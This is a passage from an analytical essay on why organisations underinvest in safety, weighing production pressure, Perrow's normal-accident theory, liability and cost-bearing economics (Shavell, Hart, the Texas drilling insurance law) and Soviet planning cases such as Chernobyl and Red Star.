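The trade-off is real, but it explains less about safety shortfalls than it may seem to. Hollnagel considers it normal and necessary, and points out that work slows down badly when people refuse to make it. In the model of safety spending, even a manager who spends the right amount trades safety against other uses of money. Limited resources explain why nobody spends without limit on safety, but not why anyone spends too little. Rasmussen's model has a similar gap. *Going Solid*, which applies it to patient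 safety, calls it descriptive rather than normative. The model describes where an organisation is likely to move, not how much risk is acceptable. An organisation that starts with a wastefully large margin could drift some way without creating a shortfall.

Hindsight is another problem, because after an accident one can always say that people were too efficient. Hollnagel himself complains that we expect people to have been thorough whenever efficiency turns out to have been a mistake. His principle does predict that people become more thorough when safety has priority, but it does not explain who sets the priorities or what makes them choose output.

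### Perrow on systems and owners

The American sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, summarises the theory. Some systems are complex, so small failures can interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff to contain it. A system with both features will sooner or later have what he calls a system accident. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, though the staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The operators reacted as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

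Perrow's typical system accident happens without production pressure, and nobody involved does anything seriously wrong. Even a plant that spends generously on safety could have one, so his theory is not that all organisations cut corners. He also denies that Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were system accidents. He writes that all three resulted from large mistakes and were clearly avoidable.

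Avoidable accidents are far more common than system accidents, and Perrow does blame these on production pressure, along with biased investigations and the passing of risks to the public. He thinks the pressure is rising in many industries because of global competition, privatisation and deregulation. It can also make system accidents more likely by multiplying the small failures that might combine. Tight coupling may also be the cheapest and fastest way to run a plant, but removing slack to save money leaves less to stop a failure from spreading.

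Perrow's most quoted remark on politics comes from the closing lines of his book, reproduced in *normal accidents*, a page from CAIDA, an American internet research centre. He blames systems rather than individual motives, individual errors "or even political ideologies", but he includes economic systems as well as technological ones. He adds that elites built these systems and that people can change or abandon them. Just before this, he criticises both states and companies when he warns against accepting that "military superiority and private profits" are worth the risks. He is harsher on business elsewhere. A passage quoted in *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) accuses American business and industry of concentrating wealth and power and leaving society to pay for their accidents.

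Evidence supports the military half of his warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system, which sells nothing and has no shareholders. In Perrow's summary, safety lost out to production pressures, "macho" values and the interests of rival groups within the organisations. This supports the general view better than Three Mile Island does, because a private company ran that plant. But the case still involves rivalry, since the United States was in an arms race, much as Brenner's feudal lords were.

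After the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Perrow (2011) still argued that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist, however hard people try to make them safe, but he now gave ownership a larger role. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he wrote that businesses often have economic incentives "not to try very hard to play it safe". He also observed that Europe's largely state-run nuclear plants appeared safer than the private plants in the United States and Japan.

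If state-run plants are safer despite using similarly complex and tightly coupled technology, the technology cannot be the whole explanation, and politics may also matter. Perrow could still keep his theory by arguing that the technology creates a risk no owner can remove, and that owners differ in how many avoidable failures they add to it.

The European comparison is weak evidence that private ownership is to blame. The countries differ in reactor designs, regulators and exposure to earthquakes and tsunamis. Many European state utilities were also monopolies for much of their history, so their plants may have been safer because they had no competitors rather than because the state owned them. Chernobyl was also a state-run plant in Europe, although Perrow was presumably thinking of countries further west. Sales of American nuclear plants allow a cleaner comparison, because the reactor stays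 the same when the owner changes.

### Why some organisations are much safer

A pressure that every organisation feels cannot by itself explain why some are far safer than others. Hollnagel puts the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at one in 7 million, and the chance of being harmed by treatment in hospital at one in ten. The figures measure different kinds of harm, and hospital patients are already ill, but a gap this large suggests that a shared pressure is not the only cause. The gap also doesn't fit the simple view that markets make organisations less safe, since airlines compete hard and many hospitals are public.

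Defenders of the general view can answer that every organisation feels the pressure, but its strength varies and some organisations resist it better. A group of researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations with unusually good safety records and spent long periods on American aircraft carriers. According to Rasmussen, they found that when the pace was high, carriers switched to a different way of working, in which people's functions overlapped heavily to protect against errors. The overlap gave the hurried crews slack, because other people could catch a mistake. This fits the prediction that slack protects safety even when output pressure is intense. It also fits the case against capitalism, because a navy can pay for the overlap out of taxes, while a firm with thin margins might regard it as waste.

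The Berkeley group's ideas grew into high-reliability theory, which emphasises training, learning from experience and making safety a goal at every level. Experts disagree about how well these measures can prevent accidents. Sagan tested the theory against the nuclear near misses he had studied and found that Perrow's explained them better. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of accidents as Perrow, but *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that she is more confident that people can manage dangerous systems safely.

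According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), Perrow thinks systems avoid errors when they have long experience of working at full scale, collect information about mistakes and serve members of the elite. Company heads and members of Congress, for example, fly often, so they have a personal interest in safe aircraft. He also expects fewer accidents where employees have strong representation.

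These answers preserve the general view but reduce how much it explains. A politician who flies every week bears some of the loss from a crash, so that example concerns *b*, the share of the loss borne. Strong employee representation matters in Noble's account of capitalism too, because it limits what employers can demand. If differences like these account for most of the variation in safety, universal pressure is only a background condition.

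### Organisations that do not minimise costs

The general view also has to account for the many organisations that do not seem to be cutting costs very hard. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist, argued that people lack the information and time to find the best option, so they "satisfice", meaning that they stop searching once they find one that is good enough. A manager may therefore leave acceptable costs alone for years.

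Richard Cyert and James March built on this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They argued that in good times firms pay their managers, workers and other members more than is needed to keep them, and let departments grow. They called this excess organisational slack. When profits fall below target, the firm looks for savings and uses up the slack. Their account suggests that cost-cutting comes in bursts after bad results. The cutbacks at Bhopal, which followed a fall in profits, match that pattern.

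The economist Harvey Leibenstein went further in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), arguing that firms commonly produce less than they could with the workers and equipment they have. He called this waste X-inefficiency. One of his examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, workers at one produced nearly twice as much as workers at the other, until new managers began to improve the weaker refinery with the same workforce. If an organisation can waste so much for so long, managers' push towards efficiency cannot be as relentless as Rasmussen suggests.

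Leibenstein thought that firms waste more when competition is weak. This helps those who blame capitalism for cost-cutting pressure, because it implies that competition removes slack that monopolies and state enterprises can keep. But not all slack protects people, as Bhopal's idle capacity showed. Surplus clerks at a refinery, for example, don't make it safer if nobody is employed to check the valves.

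Satisficing can also produce a shortfall without any pressure to save money. Managers may apply the same "good enough" standard to safety, and a year without an accident looks good enough even at a plant with only one safety barrier left. Much X-inefficiency consists of people working less hard than they could, which is the same tendency as Rasmussen's push towards less effort. An organisation with generous funding and no urgent deadline can therefore still drift, because people may skip tedious checks, such as inspecting a valve that was fine last time.

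This reply is a better defence of Rasmussen's model than of the claim that scarcity causes shortfalls. If shortfalls come from the push towards less effort rather than from tight budgets or deadlines, more money and time would not solve the problem.

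## The case that the fault lies in who pays for accidents

When a worker skips a valve inspection, he and his manager usually stand to lose far less if the valve fails than everyone affected would lose in total. Economists who study accidents trace safety shortfalls to this gap. They regard the profit motive as neither safe nor dangerous in itself, because it leads a firm to prevent accidents if the firm pays for the harm, and to save money on prevention if other people pay.

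### How the cost comes back

Employers bear some of the cost of an accident even when the law does not make them, because it stops production, injures skilled people and may wreck equipment. In *Liberalism at Work*, Noble describes a business-sponsored movement whose message was that "safety pays". OSHA makes a similar case, citing research on Californian workplaces. In the four years after a safety inspection, inspected workplaces had 9.4 per cent fewer injury claims and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than similar uninspected ones. But if safety paid so well, employers should have made the improvements without an inspection. Either the improvements cost more than they saved, or managers had overlooked the savings. If managers had overlooked them, making employers bear more of the loss might not have made them more careful.

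Courts can shift more of the cost of accidents back to employers by ordering them to compensate victims, but only if victims sue and win. In the United States before workers' compensation, an employer was not liable if the injured worker had been at all careless, if a co-worker had caused the accident, or if the danger was a normal part of the job. The Roots of Progress gives an estimate that only one in eight workers who sued received anything.

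Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with fixed payments, which many employers fund through insurance. Insurance could remove the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for each accident. Insurers restore that incentive by inspecting factories and by experience rating, which means charging more to employers with many claims. In the early American schemes, some small firms paid premiums that depended only on their industry, so an owner who made his factory safer did not lower his premium.

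Employers may also pay for danger in advance, through wages. Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying at work every year, and machine guards would halve the risk. If each worker would accept £200 a year less in return for the guards, the employer can save £200,000 a year in wages by fitting them, and will do so if they cost £150,000 a year. But if the workers believe the danger is only a quarter of what it is, they will give up only £50,000 in total, and the employer will leave the machines unguarded.

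Noble doubts that workers know enough for this to work well. They seldom have accurate information about hazards, and people tend to discount small risks, even known ones. He finds evidence of extra pay in some dangerous manual jobs, but no evidence that it makes employers much more careful when protection is expensive. Workers also need other jobs to go to, and Marx's colliers had few. People who merely live near a plant, as at Bhopal, receive no wages from it, so they cannot demand extra pay for the danger.

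### How much employers bear

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates who bears the cost of injuries and illness. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a money value on lost life, quality of life and output, and on medical care and administration. The table gives averages per case in 2025 prices.

| Type of case | Cost to society | Cost to employer | Employer's share |
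|---|---|---|---|
| Death from an accident | £2,264,000 | £111,200 | 5% |
| Injury, 7 or more days off work | £45,600 | £7,800 | 17% |
| Injury, up to 6 days off work | £1,300 | £150 | 12% |
| Illness, 7 or more days off work | £51,100 | £10,300 | 20% |

Employers bear the smallest share of the cost when a worker dies. About 89 per cent falls on the victim and the family, and most of that is the value of the lost life.

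Employers bore £4.3 billion of the £22.9 billion total cost of workplace injuries and ill health in 2023/24, or 19 per cent, according to HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025). The latest total, which Ingham (2026) reports in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*, is somewhat higher. Insurance premiums made up £1.6 billion of the employers' costs. A firm pays its premium whether or not it has an accident, so if insurers ignored each firm's record, employers could save only about 12 per cent of the total cost by taking care.

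These percentages only approximate *b*, the share of the loss borne. HSE does not count extra pay for dangerous work or damage to an employer's reputation, both of which give employers more reason to be careful than the table suggests.

American employers seem to bear a small share too. OSHA's *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015) estimates that workers' compensation covers 21 per cent of lost wages and medical costs. Workers pay half themselves, and private health insurers and taxpayers pay the rest. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Half of Workplace Injury and Illness Costs Are Borne by Injured Workers* (2015) shows that these are shares of a $250 billion total for 2007. Leigh (2011) calculated that total in *Economic Burden of Occupational Injury and Illness in the United States* from medical bills and indirect costs such as lost earnings. The 21 per cent would be smaller if the total also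 included a value for lost life, as HSE's does.

### Harm that employers do not pay for

HSE's totals also exclude diseases that appear long after exposure, which may account for most of the cost that employers escape. OSHA puts deaths from injuries at work in the United States at about 4,500 a year, and deaths from past exposure to substances such as asbestos and silica at about 50,000. It cites an estimate that as many as 97 per cent of workers with occupational illnesses receive no compensation. Doctors never connect most of these illnesses with work. When they do, the patient has usually left the job long ago, and the manager who decided against better ventilation may have left too.

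Even when an injury is obvious, the employer may not pay for it. OSHA cites a Californian study in which a third of workers whose employers had recorded an amputation had received no workers' compensation. Experience rating also gives firms a reason to hand their most dangerous jobs to temporary workers, because the staffing agency's insurance covers any injuries while the firm still controls the machines. Researchers in Washington State found that temporary workers in construction and manufacturing had twice the injury rate of other workers. Newcomers to any workplace get hurt more often, so insurance probably explains only part of the difference.

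### Firms too poor to pay

Courts cannot collect money that a firm does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that this weakens liability even if every victim sues and wins. A firm with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000, because it cannot lose more than that.

Suppose a safety device costs such a firm $5,000 and lowers the chance of the accident from 20 to 10 per cent. The device prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so society gains if the firm buys it. But it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only $3,000, so a profit-seeking firm won't buy it. Poor firms also have too much reason to enter dangerous businesses. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company might not build the plant if it had to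 pay for all the damage.

The firm in the example is under strict liability, which means it pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts treat the device as proper care, buying it frees the firm from liability and saves it an expected $6,000, which is 20 per cent of its assets, so the firm buys it. A firm with assets of $20,000 would save only $4,000 and would still not buy it. Under the negligence rule, courts must also know what a careful firm would have done, which is easier to judge when a device is missing than when supervision is poor.

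Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. The firm in the example has only $30,000, so seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go towards harm it could never have paid for itself. A government can make insurance compulsory, but this improves safety only if insurers can see how careful a firm is. An insurer that can check for the device might charge $10,000 with it and $20,000 without, and the firm will then buy the device. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way, and the firm no longer risks even its own $30,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also finds that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how careful firms are. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

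Texas provides some of the best evidence that the problem is real. A 2001 law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

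In Texas, *b* rose while the drillers stayed private and kept competing, so the study is close to an ideal test of the economists' view, although it measured environmental damage rather than injuries to workers. It also bears on Marx's argument about competition. Firms that could use bankruptcy to avoid paying for their damage had an advantage over firms that could not. When the law reduced that advantage, competition shifted business towards the cleaner firms.

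ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes Remnant, a thinly funded driller that arrived in New Mexico's oil fields in 2015, filed for bankruptcy protection within four years and left 401 wells behind. A few are still pumping, but more are idle and may have no owner to plug them. Bankruptcy courts can do little in such cases. Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), says, "If the money is gone, the money is gone." Rich companies can create the same problem deliberately by putting a dangerous operation into a subsidiary that owns very little.

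### Savings that a contractor keeps

A firm can also let its own customer bear the harm. In the model of Hart and colleagues, the customer is a government that needs someone to run a service such as a prison. The contract cannot cover every improvement the manager might make or every cost cut that might damage quality, so the outcome depends on who has the right to approve these changes.

A private contractor who controls a prison can hire cheaper guards without asking anyone, and he keeps the whole saving while the government suffers the damage. If he thinks of an improvement, he has to persuade the government to pay for it, and the model assumes that they share the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both cuts and improvements. The official who decides weighs the damage against the saving, so the manager gains nothing from cuts that do more harm than good. But the manager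 receives at most half of any net gain, and less if the government can replace him and still use his idea, so he has little reason to look for savings or improvements.

Let effort *e* on cutting costs save *c(e)* and do hidden damage *d(e)*, and let effort *i* on quality add a benefit *q(i)*. Society does best when the manager maximises

c(e) − d(e) + q(i) − e − i.

The private contractor instead maximises

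c(e) + ½q(i) − e − i,

which leaves out the damage completely. The public manager maximises

½λ[c(e) − d(e) + q(i)] − e − i,

where λ runs from 0, for a manager whom the government can easily replace, to 1, for one it cannot replace. The contractor therefore cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both.

The next table uses invented numbers, in thousands of pounds. It ignores quality improvements and assumes that c(e) = 20√e and λ = 0.5.

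| Hidden damage per £1 saved | Who runs the service | Saving | Hidden damage | Effort | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | Private contractor | 200 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 10p | Public manager | 45 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| 80p | Private contractor | 200 | 160 | 100 | −60 |
| 80p | Public manager | 10 | 8 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The contractor saves 200 in both cases, so an auditor who looked only at costs would see no difference between them. Society gains more from the contractor when the hidden damage is small and loses when it is large. With these numbers, the two arrangements are equally good when each pound saved causes about 43p of damage.

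Private provision is better when cutting costs does little hidden damage, as in rubbish collection. It is also better when there are few costs to cut and public managers have weak incentives to improve quality. Weapons are a good candidate for private supply because a contract can specify how they must perform. Public provision is better when the damage from cuts is almost as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public managers have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them. Competition strengthens the case for private provision if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, which prisoners cannot do.

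Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from a cut never exceeds the money it saves. In the cuts that create a safety shortfall, it does, so the case against the contractor should be stronger for safety than their model suggests. But they also assume that the official can see the damage, even if he could not prove it in court. Officials often cannot see that a rare accident has become more likely, so they may approve a dangerous cut as readily as a contractor would make it.

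The evidence from prisons is limited but suggestive. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state's evaluators still rated all three highly, partly because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

### When public bodies escape the cost

The official in the model acts purely in society's interest, but real officials may have little to lose when a service goes wrong. ESMOR won a federal contract to run an immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with a low bid based on low wages. It hired former warehouse guards and broke the contract's training rules. When a riot started in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The Immigration and Naturalization Service, the agency responsible, had not done all it could to enforce the contract,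 and Hart and colleagues point to the weak incentives inside such agencies.

People who blame capitalism expect safety to improve when organisations don't have to compete for profit, and people who blame scarcity expect it to improve when money and time are plentiful. Economists would expect neither change to be enough if those in charge still lose little from an accident. A well-funded public agency with no rivals or urgent deadlines could still neglect safety if someone else bore the consequences.

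A generous compensation scheme can look after injured workers well while giving managers little reason to prevent the next injury. This may be true of American federal agencies. Their injured employees receive prompt benefits of a European standard, according to *The European influence on workers' compensation reform in the United States*. But most agencies include the cost in their annual budget requests to Congress. If Congress grants the money, an agency with many injuries has no less to spend on its other work.

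Private managers can escape the cost too. Shareholders pay the damages when a postponed repair causes an accident, and the manager who postponed it may have moved to another job. The value of *b* depends on what the decision-makers themselves expect to lose, including their jobs and reputations. Counting these personal losses makes the view more realistic but harder to disprove, because one can explain almost any shortfall afterwards by saying that someone had too little to lose. The Texas study avoids this problem because the law changed what drillers stood to lose before anyone measured the result.

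### Who decides who pays

Critics of capitalism can accept all of this and still blame capitalism. They can argue that if safety depends on *b*, it depends on whoever writes the laws on liability, compensation and bankruptcy, and that firms use their money and influence to keep those laws weak. According to Noble, workers often fail to resist because their jobs and wages depend on profitable firms, so unions tend to bargain for higher pay and leave control of the work to employers. He calls American workers' compensation "somewhat miserly" compared with most northern European systems.

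The share of injury costs that employers bear can fall. OSHA blames state legislatures and courts for making it harder for injured workers to collect benefits. GBH's *Federal Regulators Link Workers' Comp Failures to Income Inequality* (2015) reports that ProPublica and NPR journalists reached similar conclusions about a decade of changes to the law, including benefit cuts. In Australia, injured workers bore 44 per cent of the cost of work injuries and disease in 2000 and about three quarters by 2013, according to *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia*. These trends fit the critics' argument, but they do not show that employers' lobbying caused them.

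Private prison companies are a more direct example. Hart and colleagues cite newspaper reports that ESMOR lobbied politicians and made political contributions to win contracts. They also extend their model to a politician who takes bribes. This politician always prefers to privatise, because a contractor will pay a bribe for the profits they expect to make, while a public manager will pay nothing for a post from which the government could dismiss them the next day.

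Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that governments should generally combine liability with regulation, because regulators know too little about the risks and firms may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay damages. But a firm with enough influence to weaken liability law can probably weaken regulation as well.

Still, capitalist countries have made very different choices about how much employers pay for accidents. When Noble was writing in the 1980s, France and Finland set insurance rates to deter accidents as much as possible, while Britain charged a flat rate. Germany introduced workers' compensation in 1884 under Bismarck, who is said to have borrowed the idea from the socialists to weaken their appeal. American states sharply raised the price of accidents in the 1910s, and Texas did the same for its small drillers in 2001. Business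 influence may push *b* down, but not always, and a theory that blames capitalism alone cannot explain why it succeeds more in some capitalist countries than in others.

A state that owns factories also writes the compensation law, employs the inspectors and can decide whether accident figures become public. It therefore has at least as much opportunity as a private company to make victims bear the cost of accidents.

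## Safety in planned economies

The Soviet Union's state-owned factories had no shareholders, and from the late 1920s few had to outsell a rival to survive. If the pressure on safety comes from private profit or competition, it should have been much weaker there.

### Targets, bonuses and storming

The Politburo, the committee that led the Communist Party, set the country's priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009), most managers' rewards and reputations depended on the ratio of their output to the plan.

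A bonus that depends on reaching a target makes the last few units needed to reach it very valuable. Suppose a director receives 300 roubles if his factory builds 100 machines in a month, and nothing if it builds 99. Stopping the line for repairs on the last day may cost him the whole bonus. If the factory has already built 100, the same repair costs him nothing. A private owner would lose about a day's profit in either case.

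Late deliveries added to the pressure. Factories often waited for parts at the start of the month and rushed at the end, which Russians called storming. Suppose a factory must build 100 machines in 25 working days and can safely build four a day, but missing parts hold it to two a day for the first ten days. It must then build 80 machines in 15 days, or 5.3 a day, which is a third above the safe pace, even if the director is not trying to save money.

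A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one next time, which economists call the ratchet effect. Directors therefore had a reason to stop just above the target and hide how much their factories could produce. They also hoarded workers and materials. This hidden capacity was slack that may have protected people, but a director who revealed it in a good month risked losing it to a higher target.

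Harrison finds that managers also commonly reported goods that did not exist, though usually on a small scale. Some "borrowed" output from the next period, which only postponed the pressure, since a factory with a monthly target of 100 machines that borrows five this month must build 105 the next. After a government decree against false reports in 1946, courts convicted 242 people in four months and sentenced four of them to death. In most periods offenders received only a reprimand, but false reporting suggests that missing a target worried managers more than breaking the law.

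Ordinary workers felt the pressure through their pay. Filtzer's *Labor discipline and the decline of the Soviet system* describes how managers raised output quotas and cut the payment for each job during the First Five-Year Plan of 1928 to 1932. Unlike Marx's colliers, these workers were in short supply, and many left to find better conditions. The authorities responded by treating changing jobs as a breach of discipline.

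### Easy money and scarce parts

Soviet enterprises usually had soft budget constraints. In Kornai's account, managers in this position pay less attention to prices and ask for more materials and equipment than they would if they had to pay for them out of earnings. When every enterprise does this, demand exceeds supply, and enterprises struggle to get materials and equipment even though they can easily get money.

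*János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* attributes soft budgets more to planners' lack of the knowledge that markets provide than to weak incentives. For example, a ministry that cannot tell a wasteful factory from one with an impossible plan may rescue both. Under either explanation, factories face only weak pressure to cut costs.

The model of safety spending used a single weight on resources, *m*, but a model of a planned enterprise needs at least two, such as one for money and one for production time. Suppose a manager would bear all the harm of an accident and values money at half its worth to society, so *m* is 0.5. He would spend 30.0 on a safety measure that he can buy, compared with the social best of 23.0. If the measure instead uses production time, which he values at three times its worth, he would spend only 12.0. He might therefore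 buy plenty of protective equipment and still refuse to stop the line, though in practice he might not be able to get the equipment.

Even if planned enterprises neglected safety in the rush to meet targets, that would not refute Brenner's narrower claim about continuous cost-cutting. Soviet factories were wasteful, as he and Wood would expect of producers that did not depend on a market.

### What the accident figures can show

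Soviet publications of the 1920s reported a sharp rise in accidents. Moscow's largest textile factories had 48 accidents per 1,000 workers in 1926, compared with 23.9 in 1912, under the tsar. In the first three months of 1927, the accident rate across industry was 30 per cent higher than a year earlier. A shortage of money was not the only obstacle to safety, since works in the Urals spent only 11,000 of the 294,000 roubles assigned to them for safety improvements in 1926.

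Critics of the regime collected these figures and had a strong motive to choose the worst. Better reporting may also explain part of the increase. More importantly, this was not yet a planned economy. Under the New Economic Policy, which began in 1921, state factories sold goods on markets and had to watch their costs. The figures suggest that public ownership did not by itself make work safe, but they are also consistent with the view that markets are to blame.

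Soviet accident figures from the 1980s are limited. *High Soviet Toll in Mines*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, cites a Soviet weekly that named mining as the worst industry for accidents and counted 876 miners killed in 1987. This total does not show whether planning made mining more dangerous. That would require comparing death rates in similar mines in planned and market economies, because deep and gassy seams are dangerous under any system.

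Officials who inflated their output figures could also leave injuries out of their reports. Harrison discusses the economist Alec Nove's argument that managers probably cheated about equally every year, so false reports distorted figures for the level of Soviet output more than those for its growth. Trends in accident figures could be more reliable than the totals for the same reason, but only while the rules and penalties for reporting stayed the same.

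East and West Germany would make a better comparison than Russia before and after its revolution, because they inherited the same industrial traditions and accident insurance system, then spent four decades under different economic systems. Even then, it would be most reliable to compare deaths within a single industry, because injuries are easier to hide than deaths and the two countries had different mixes of industries.

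### A Hungarian tractor factory

We cannot tell from accident rates why people took risks. The Hungarian writer Miklós Haraszti gives a rare account from inside a state factory, the Red Star tractor factory in Budapest, where he worked in the early 1970s. He operated milling machines, which cut metal with rotating blades. In *I Have Heard the Iron Cry*, he explains that he had to run two at once, although each needed one person's full effort.

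Red Star paid its millers by the piece. *No Condescending Saviors* (Ignatin, 1976) reprints Haraszti's description of "looting", the workers' word for ignoring the technical instructions to produce faster. An experienced miller called M. held large pieces of metal on the machine with his body weight instead of clamping them. This saved him two minutes in every ten, but a flaw in the metal could have torn the piece out of his hands. Haraszti himself worked at almost three times the official speed on one job, and the inspectors accepted the results.

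The foreman had good reasons to overlook the harm caused by faster work. Higher productivity raised his bonus and his standing, while he recorded accidents and damage to machines under other headings. Economists see the same problem behind safety shortfalls in private firms, where the people who gain from speed bear little of the harm it causes.

Looting did not make the workers rich either. Lämmel, a historian of dissident thought, explains that their higher speed became the basis for tighter norms, so they later had to do more work for the same pay. The workers' own efforts increased the pressure on them, much as one mill owner's longer hours forced his rivals to lengthen theirs.

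Red Star was strict about wages but careless about equipment. When a milling disc broke and a piece flew past Haraszti's head, a neighbour reassured him that the store had more discs. Another miller, angry at being given badly paid work, dropped a heavy cutting head on the floor and smashed its teeth with a hammer. The foreman had it taken away and did not ask him to pay. A private owner who watched his costs would hardly have tolerated this. A soft budget could thus exist alongside intense pressure on workers.

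Haraszti also compares piece-workers with hourly-paid workers, who had no reason to exceed the required output and preferred to work more slowly. Both groups worked in the same economy, so the difference must come from the form of payment. A Hungarian management expert praised piece wages as the ideal socialist wage, although Marx had called them the form of pay best suited to capitalism.

Haraszti was one observer with a strong political purpose, and he did not count injuries. The state took his criticism seriously enough that a Budapest court gave him a suspended sentence for his report in 1974, but that does not show that Red Star was typical. Hungary was also not a pure planned economy by then, because a reform in January 1968 had abolished most compulsory output targets and let firms deal with one another largely through markets. Red Star is therefore good evidence that state ownership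 does not remove output pressure, but weaker evidence about Soviet planning.

### Output and economy at Chernobyl

The IAEA's 1992 report includes a study by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, who worked for the nuclear regulator. Soviet officials had originally blamed the operators almost entirely. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* notes that Shteynberg's commission contradicted the earlier account of the operators' errors. The regulator had its own reasons to blame the designers, but the commission quotes many technical documents from before the accident.

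Pressure for output affected Chernobyl's unit 4 reactor from the beginning. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, it started up before the end of 1983 to meet a deadline for energy production, and its staff skipped some of the usual tests. One of these concerned a power cut, when the cooling pumps would need electricity from emergency diesel generators that took more than a minute to reach full speed. Engineers hoped that the turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down. They were still testing this safety feature when the reactor exploded in 1986.

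On 25 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl had reduced the reactor to half power for the test when the electricity controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so they kept supplying the grid for about nine more hours. The IAEA's advisers link the long period at half power and the further reduction that followed to the reactor's unstable state during the test. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation at a meeting on the accident in Vienna, said the operators felt extreme pressure to finish that night because otherwise they would have to wait a year.

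Shteynberg's commission also criticised the system of rewards and penalties at Soviet nuclear plants for encouraging staff to choose planned production over safety when the two conflicted. Haraszti's foreman was in a similar position.

Cost also influenced the design. Engineers wanted to use each load of fuel for a long time, which the commission describes as a search for high economic efficiency. As the fuel aged, steam bubbles in the cooling water increasingly sped up the nuclear reaction, so a rise in power could cause a further rise. The designers also avoided a complete emergency shutdown in most situations, to maintain production rather than to save money, because the electricity grid relied heavily on the plant.

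Shutdown depended on rods that slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. As the design developed, it lost most of the rods reserved for emergencies, and the rods' absorbing sections became shorter, as the table shows. The reactor core was 7 metres high.

| Stage of the design | All control rods | Emergency rods | Usual length of absorbing section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of 1965 | 212 | 68 | 7 m |
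| Technical design | 179 | 20 | 6 m |
| First reactors built | 179 | 21 | 5 m |
| Later reactors, including Chernobyl 4 | 211 | 24 | 5 m |

The commission does not say that anyone made these changes to save money, but it does show that officials were willing to accept higher costs when equipment was easier to obtain. They considered three types of reactor for Chernobyl and built the one with the worst engineering and economic prospects. The ministries had first approved a gas-cooled reactor, but changed their minds in 1969 because equipment for the type they built was easier to obtain. We would expect this choice where parts are scarcer than money.

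Scarcity can therefore explain much of what happened at Chernobyl, but so can the fact that decision-makers did not bear the consequences of their decisions. Ministries took the most important decisions, yet no organisation was fully responsible for a plant's safety. The nuclear regulator was only three years old and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. After an accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975, officials blamed a manufacturing defect and did not tell the managers of the other plants about the reactor's real weaknesses.

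Ignorance also contributed. Soviet computing was out of date, and the designers had not calculated how bad the consequences of the reactor's flaws could be. But engineers had found the flaw in the shutdown rods during the start-up of Chernobyl 4 itself, and had proposed ways to correct it. Less than six weeks after the explosion, officials announced the main improvements, including more neutron absorbers and changes to the positions of the rods. The people in charge could have made at least some of these changes earlier if they had thought them urgent.

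### Two plutonium plants

The first Soviet plutonium plant, unlike Chernobyl, has a close Western equivalent. *Plutopia* (2013), by the historian Kate Brown, compares the Soviet plant, Mayak in the Urals, with its American predecessor, Hanford in Washington State. The United States built Hanford during the Second World War to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union built Mayak soon afterwards to catch up. Both plants operated in secret for governments that wanted plutonium quickly and cared much less about its cost.

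In Brown's account, the American plutonium plant at Hanford and the Soviet plant at Mayak each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over about four decades. Managers at Hanford processed fuel after only a short cooling period, which gave them plutonium sooner but released more radioactive iodine. Mayak dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water, and in 1957 one of its waste tanks exploded. The private company DuPont built and first ran Hanford, but the government covered its costs and paid it a fee of one dollar. DuPont therefore had a soft budget constraint and almost no profit to make from the work.

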